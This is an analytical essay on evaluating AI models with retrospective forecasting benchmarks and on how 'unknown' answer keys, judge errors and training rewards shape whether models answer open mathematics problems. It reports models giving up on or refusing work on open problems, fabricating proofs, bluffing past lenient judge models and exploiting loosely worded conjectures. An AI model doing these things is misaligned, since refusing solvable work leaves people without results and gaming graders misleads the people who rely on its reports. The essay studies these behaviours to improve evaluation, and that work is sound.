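FABench (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*) is a set of 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026. It is designed to keep later information from agents without limiting them to pages collected for each question. Agents can search an archive of about 20 million news pages that a web crawler saved before July, plus old versions of Wikipedia articles. The archive has its own search program, so later events can't affect the ranking of results. Agents can also search the live web, where a judge model withholds any page that seems to contain later information.

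The judge sees neither the question nor its answer. A filter that has access to the answer can remove the best evidence. In an earlier system that Wang and colleagues describe, such a filter withheld an accurate prediction of an award nomination because it matched the outcome, even though the prediction was published two days before the announcement. FABench's judge withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When the researchers reran it on 3,087 pages with more reasoning effort, it reached the same decision on 95.7% of them. Both runs used the same model, so the same mistakes could appear in both.

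The archive is a better check because its pages can't contain later information. Using both sources raised the eight models' Brier Index by 3.4 points on average, and the archive alone produced about four fifths of that gain. The screened web search alone beat the archive by only 0.9 points, so leaked pages can't have caused much of the improvement. The models also made mistakes that leaked results would have prevented. They gave a 72% to 99% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend, but it took $43.1 million.

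On the 54 questions with a matching Polymarket contract, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 points below the market price and 2.7 points above it. This fits the live results, although 54 questions are too few to show whether the models or the market did better.

FABench's questions are less well protected than its evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models that could see the outcomes wrote some of the questions, and that this may have affected which events the models chose.

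Bench to the Future uses stored pages but ranks them with a live Google search, so clues like the one about Wuhan may remain. Its latest questions are from late April and May 2026, close to Claude Opus 5's training cutoff of May 2026. FutureSearch asked Claude about five events from May, including the winners of the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision, and it got none right. Claude's lead over other models was also no larger on the questions closest to its cutoff. Five events are a small sample, but together these checks make it unlikely that Claude remembered many outcomes. Knowing the news of spring 2026 better than other models may still have helped it search.

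### A shrinking supply of clean questions

Retrospective questions stop being valid tests as newer models train on later data. The first edition of Bench to the Future had 299 questions, and by April 2026 most leading models had training cutoffs later than those questions. Liptay and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7, which has a January 2026 cutoff, already seemed to use knowledge of later events on the second edition.

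Forecasters can easily replace expired questions, because thousands of events resolve every month. FutureSearch has to collect web pages while the new questions are still open. Wang and colleagues can write questions afterwards for any date that their news archive covers, and they have already built another set for 1 March 2026.

Developers can also tune a system to a retrospective test by running the test repeatedly. FutureSearch accepts this risk and treats live tournaments as the final test. Its agent ranks second of 284 in Metaculus's summer tournament, which suggests that much of its improvement on old questions carried over to new ones. It seems sensible to use retrospective tests to choose between versions and live ones to judge the result.

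Mathematicians can't produce newly solved problems on demand. Only 5 of the 40 answered problems in the *OpenFrontiers* experiment can be used to test DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, because the researchers don't know its training cutoff and use its September release date instead. Epoch AI plans to compare models only on the problems in its Erdős set that were still unsolved at every model's cutoff. This excludes problems with published solutions, but a fair comparison would also have to exclude problems solved by related models. As a company's models solve more problems, fewer remain for testing its next model.

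## What an "unknown" key costs a model that finds the answer

A model that finds an answer can earn credit on a retrospective test, but it loses marks when the answer key is "unknown".

Take 100 unknown-keyed items, all open questions in mathematics. Model A abstains on every one. Model B proves 5 and abstains on the other 95. Model C makes up 5 answers and abstains on 95. The table compares the key with two other scoring rules, both of which assume that somebody can check the answers:

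| Model | "Unknown" key | 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: abstains on all | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B: proves 5 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| C: invents 5 | 95 | 0 | −5 |

Under this key, B loses only five marks on a test of 100 items. The bigger problem is that B and C get the same score, so readers can't tell B's five discoveries from C's five fabrications. Ordinary accuracy instead gives A and C the same score, and only the rule with a penalty gives all three different scores.

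B also loses more points the more problems it can solve. People and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-mentioned problems in six months. A model that could do the same on this test would score 68, and one that proved all 100 would score zero.

### When answering pays

Let $q$ be the chance that a model's answer is right and $c$ the penalty for a wrong one. If a right answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0, the expected score for answering is $q - c(1-q)$, so answering pays if

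$$q > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

A model should answer if it is more than 50% sure when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, and more than 90% sure when the penalty is 9. Even with a penalty of 99, a model that is certain of its proof scores higher by submitting it. The "unknown" key is stricter than any penalty, because abstaining earns 1 and answering earns 0 whatever $q$ is.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes telling models the threshold. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than $t$ confident, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for mistakes. Putting $c = t/(1-t)$ into the formula above gives a threshold of exactly $t$. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Some human exams work similarly, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT.

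They criticize the opposite kind of test. Nine of the ten popular AI tests they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". Guessing always improves the expected score on such a test, however small $q$ is, but never does on an item whose key is "unknown". A model trained on both kinds could learn to guess when a question looks like an exam question and decline when it looks like an open problem, without ever estimating $q$.

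Stating the target matters because no model is best at every penalty unless it knows which one applies. It also lets a tester ask the same questions with targets of 50%, 75% and 90%, and check whether the model answers fewer of them and gets a larger share of those right as the target rises. Models may not follow such instructions, though. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) study how models answer factual questions with checkable answers when the prompt announces the rewards. They describe current models as often failing to abstain even when uncertain.

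This scheme needs one change for open questions in mathematics. A model that gives the Riemann hypothesis a 95% chance of being true would gain by answering "yes" under any penalty below 19, without proving anything. The tester should therefore count an answer as right only if it comes with a valid proof or disproof. Then $q$ is the chance that the proof or disproof is valid.

### How well models know their chances

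A threshold helps only if the model can estimate $q$. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved spaces. They asked it to choose open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to state its chance for each. They then removed those that were badly stated or already solved, which left 87. The model's stated chances averaged 62%, but it solved 9, or 10%.

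The last column gives the penalty at which answering every problem in the row would have broken even:

| Stated chance | Problems | Solved | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 0.21 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the tester had set a target of 75% and the model had answered whenever it gave itself at least that chance of being right, it would have answered 17 problems and solved 4, for a score of $4 - 3 \times 13 = -35$. The model did better on the problems it was more confident about, but the chances it stated were far too high.

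However, the model made these forecasts before it started work, and it was much more careful afterwards. Of the 92 problems that were still open when it made its forecasts, it submitted answers to only 11. Nine of those settled the question the mathematicians had meant to ask, and the other two exploited conditions missing from the wording. With the same penalty of 3, those 11 answers would have scored $9 - 3 \times 2 = 3$. A second copy of the model had checked each claimed solution, and the researchers later had all nine proofs written in Lean, although some of the Lean versions assume geometric facts that the library doesn't yet contain.

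$q$ can be very low when a model first reads an open question and high once it has finished a proof. Averages over whole tests mostly describe the first situation. Li and colleagues report a best mean solve rate of 14.0% from their four judges, and GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of Epoch AI's Erdős problems in its official run. If those models had to answer every item, they would lose marks overall under any penalty above 0.16 and 0.03 respectively. But a model that can tell which of its proofs work can answer only those items.

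ProofCouncil, the system that did best in First Proof, seems fairly reliable when it claims to have solved a problem. Its developers collected open problems from mathematicians, mainly at ETH Zurich, and sent the results back for review. According to *ProofCouncil* (2026), none of the 21 reviews reported that an output claiming to solve the stated problem was false. Even if all 21 covered a claimed solution, the true error rate could be as high as about 13%. At that rate, answering would raise the expected score under any penalty up to about 6.5.

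### A grader that makes mistakes

So far, the tester has always known whether an answer is right. Suppose instead that a judge model passes right answers with probability $s$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. An answer that passes earns 1, an answer that fails earns 0, and abstaining earns $a$. The expected score for answering is $qs + (1-q)f$. As long as the judge passes right answers more often than wrong ones, answering pays if

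$$q > \frac{a-f}{s-f}.$$

The reward for abstaining, $a$, has to lie between $f$ and $s$. If $a$ is at least $s$, answering never beats abstaining, because even a certain discovery scores only $s$ on average. If $a$ is below $f$, answering always beats abstaining, because the judge accepts even complete fabrications often enough. The "unknown" key is the extreme case in which no answer passes and abstaining scores 1.

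For UQ's best judge, $s$ is about 0.246 and $f$ about 0.055. With a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, a model should answer if $q$ is above about 0.23. With a reward of 0.25, it should abstain even if it has a proof that is certainly correct. A tester might choose 0.25 because it looks like modest partial credit.

The table applies the formula to three of the judges tested by Nie and colleagues. The last column gives the reward for abstaining that would make answering pay above 50%:

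| Grader | Passes wrong answers ($f$) | Passes right answers ($s$) | Reward for a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| UQ's best judge | 5.5% | 24.6% | 0.15 |
| o3, simple prompt | 44.8% | 78.5% | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 88.7% | 90.8% | 0.90 |

With Claude as the judge, the reward for answering "unknown" has to fall within a range only 0.02 wide. If the reward is any lower, bluffing always scores better than answering "unknown", and if it is any higher, even a model that has found the answer scores better by saying "unknown". UQ's best judge has better precision than o3 with a simple prompt, but it allows a narrower range because it rejects three quarters of the right answers.

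A tester can't know these rates precisely either. The 24.6% comes from 65 right answers, so the true rate could be from about 14% to 35%, and it could be even lower on open questions. If it were 14%, a reward of 0.15 would be too high, and the tester would have accidentally recreated the effect of the "unknown" key.

### Pending marks and score ranges

A tester who can't yet tell whether an answer is right doesn't have to mark it. The answer can go into a third category, pending, until somebody confirms or refutes it. If a model has $R$ answers confirmed as right, $W$ confirmed as wrong and $P$ pending, its score lies between

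$$R - cW - cP \quad\text{and}\quad R - cW + P.$$

The lowest score assumes that every pending answer is wrong, and the highest that every one is right. With a penalty of 1, the three models would get these scores:

| Model | Before anyone checks | After two answers are checked | After all five are checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −5 to 5 | −1 to 5 | 5 |
| C | −5 to 5 | −5 to 1 | −5 |

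B and C start with the same range, which is fair because nobody can yet tell them apart. The "unknown" key also scores them equally at the start, but it keeps their scores equal afterwards.

UQ's results give an example of such a range. Of the 144 questions with an answer that had passed the judge, people had confirmed a right answer for 10 and found only wrong ones for 81, and 53 were still waiting to be checked. With a penalty of 1 and one answer counted per question, the score is between $10 - 81 - 53 = -124$ and $10 - 81 + 53 = -18$. Even the top of that range is below 0, so these models would have done better to abstain on all 144. If the unchecked answers are right as often as the checked ones, the score would be about −112.

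Unchecked answers may well be worse than checked ones. A proof in Lean can pass within hours, while a wrong 200-page argument may stay pending for years because nobody wants to read it. Over time, the pending answers will increasingly be those nobody thought worth checking, so a model's true score is probably closer to the bottom of its range than the top.

Using only one end of the range can distort a ranking. If models are ranked by their highest possible score, one could come first by submitting 100 proofs that nobody can follow. If they are ranked by their lowest, B would be below A until somebody read B's proofs. Publishing both scores avoids this, and limiting how many pending answers each model may have would prevent any model from overwhelming the reviewers. The tester also needs to publish every later change with its date, as Epoch AI does for its Open Problems set.

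### Using the key as a training reward

A published score is easier to correct than a model that has already trained on it. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model answer the same question several times, then adjusts the model to make the responses with higher rewards more likely. Many methods compare each response's reward with the group's average.

Suppose a model responds 16 times to an open question. One response is a correct proof and the other 15 are "I don't know". An "unknown" key gives 1 for abstaining and 0 for answering, so the average reward is 15/16, or about 0.94. The proof is 0.94 below average and each abstention is 0.06 above it, so training makes the proof less likely. If a checker instead gives 1 for the proof and 0 for abstaining, the proof is 0.94 above average and training makes it more likely. If the one answer is a bluff rather than a proof, the "unknown"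 key discourages it just as strongly, which is the effect the key's defenders want.

Training on questions without an answer makes models more cautious. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made models more likely to invent answers to unanswerable mathematics problems. When such problems made up 10% of the training set, the models regained much of their caution with little loss of accuracy. At a higher share, such as 50%, they could get worse at answerable problems. The researchers had deliberately made the problems unanswerable, so training never rewarded "I don't know" over a true answer. Developers can therefore get this benefit without using open questions.

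Penalties for wrong answers can also be too high. In the experiments of *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model trained on school word problems got 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. By the formula above, it should have learned to answer only the problems on which its chance of being right exceeded the threshold, but it was much less selective. With low penalties, it still answered most of the problems below the threshold. With a penalty that set the threshold at 90%, only 80% of its answers were right in one run and 77% in another, and it came to abstain even on problems it always solved. With a penalty in between, it abstained on 11% of the problems it had originally solved in at most five of eight tries, and on 1% of the others.

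If training on open questions works the same way, a model could learn a general habit of declining, since it has a low chance of answering most of them correctly. It would then also decline the few that it could have answered.

Such a habit is hard to undo because if all 16 responses are "I don't know", they all get the same reward, and comparing them gives the developer nothing to train on. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a theory of how penalised training collapses in this way, and presents its results as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues. Their thresholds specify what a model should do given its chance of being right, but don't guarantee that training will produce that behaviour.

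*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives a model a fixed positive reward for abstaining partway through its reasoning, and uses the size of the reward to control how often the model abstains. *TIAR* (2026) instead sets the reward to $1 - 2\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the share of the model's current attempts at the question that are right, so the reward shrinks as the model learns to find the answer. When every attempt fails, abstaining earns 1, as it does under an "unknown" key. It earns 0 when half the attempts succeed and $-1$ when all of them do.

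Another option is to stop rewarding abstention and ask for a confidence instead. The repair in *Abstention as an Action* is close to an earlier method that rewards a correct answer and subtracts a Brier score for the stated confidence. If both parts have equal weight, a model that honestly states its chance $q$ can expect

$$q - q(1-q) = q^2.$$

This is always positive, so a model does better by trying even a question it will probably fail, as long as it reports how doubtful its answer is. The correctness part is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect result by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. Both this method and *TIAR* need a person or system to check the answers during training, and an "unknown" key doesn't provide that check.

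### Do models give up on open questions?

There is some direct evidence that models sometimes answer that a problem is open. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. It states that in any network without a bridge (a line whose removal would disconnect part of the network), some collection of loops covers every line exactly twice. In *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*, OpenAI tells the model to assume that a proof exists, to work for at least eight hours before giving up, and not to answer that the conjecture is open. OpenAI probably included that last instruction because the model sometimes gave that answer.

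The mathematician Andrew Sutherland similarly described most of the prompt as a way to get the model to put in the effort, in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. The article adds that many mathematicians have seen models cite people's failed attempts as a reason not to look for a new proof, though this evidence is anecdotal.

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, saw the same behaviour with 200 conjectures picked at random from recent papers. They first gave each conjecture to GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. It made a median of 40 search queries per conjecture, and some of its responses seemed to focus more on the literature and the conjecture's status than on the mathematics. For the unresolved conjectures, the researchers switched off search and added the instruction "Do not stop because the problem is labeled open".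 GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then proposed answers to 26 of the remaining 118, and GPT-6 Astra Pro to 17 of the 92 still left. But both models were chosen because they were stronger, and both could build on the earlier attempts, so the new instruction may have contributed little.

The first attempt also produced answers to 82 of the 200, although the prompt allowed "unresolved" and warned that a flawed proof was far worse. So models don't give up on everything that lacks an answer. Most of these conjectures were only months old, and a model is less likely to have read that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove them. (The 125 proposed answers aren't 125 discoveries. Experts haven't checked them, and some of the counterexamples exploit careless wording.)

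None of this shows that "unknown" keys cause the behaviour. Models are trained on a lot of text that describes famous problems as unsolved, which might be enough to make them give up. Developers also have reasons to stop models from spending hours on questions they will probably fail. The agents that quit within minutes in *OpenFrontiers* could have done so for either reason.

In a fairly simple controlled experiment, a tester could take problems solved after a model's training cutoff, call each one a famous open problem in half the runs and a difficult exercise in the other half, and compare how long the model works and how often it succeeds. Repeating this before and after training on items whose answer key is "unknown" would show whether that training causes any difference.

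Telling a model to keep going is also risky. If the cycle double cover conjecture had been false, a prompt that told the model to assume a proof existed and return only with one would have encouraged it to make one up. OpenAI tried to guard against this by having some of the model's agents check every candidate proof for errors.

### When avoiding fabrications matters more

Defenders of the key can accept that it punishes discovery and still think the price worth paying. Discoveries are rare and fabrications are common, so a model that abstains too often may do less harm than one that answers too often. This is right whenever $q$ is below $c/(1+c)$. Put another way, a discovery has to be worth more than $(1-q)/q$ fabrications before it pays to let a model answer. That number varies enormously:

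| Claimed answers | Share right | Fabrications that one discovery must outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed proofs of a famous problem, if one in 1,000 is valid | 0.1% | 999 |
| UQ answers that passed the judge and that people checked | 11% | 8.1 |
| Two models' proofs in First Proof's February trial | 20% | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra's proofs in First Proof's October round | 70% | 0.43 |
| Answers submitted in Khaitan and colleagues' study | 82% | 0.22 |

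In the first row, the defenders are right about most questions, though they may be wrong about the Riemann hypothesis, since many mathematicians would gladly put up with a thousand bad proofs to get a good one. In the last two rows, they are right only if the harm from a fabrication is more than 2.3 times the benefit of a discovery for Astra, and more than 4.5 times for the geometry conjectures.

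If a patient asks whether two drugs are safe together and nobody has tested them, an invented "yes" could be fatal, so $c$ is very high. A model can't run the trial that would answer the question, so $q$ is low. When Lean rejects a false proof before anyone reads it, $c$ is close to zero because the proof wastes only some computing time.

But if fabrication does great harm, that justifies a high penalty for wrong answers, not an "unknown" key. With a penalty of 99, models A, B and C would score 0, 5 and −495, so B, with its five proofs, would still come first, and C, the fabricator, would come last. The average $q$ for all models doesn't justify B's loss either. B and C together are right half the time, but only because B's answers are all right and C's are all wrong.

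What the key does offer is that nobody has to check anything. Suppose that checking an answer costs $k$, measured so that a discovery is worth 1. Asking for answers is then worthwhile only if $q - c(1-q) - k$ is positive, which requires

$$q > \frac{c+k}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 1$ and $k = 0.5$, the threshold rises from 50% to 75%. If $k$ is 1 or more, no answer is worth having, and the tester may as well accept only "unknown". That could be true of a minor conjecture whose claimed proof would take a specialist weeks to read, but it isn't true of an important one with a complete proof in Lean, because a computer does most of the checking.
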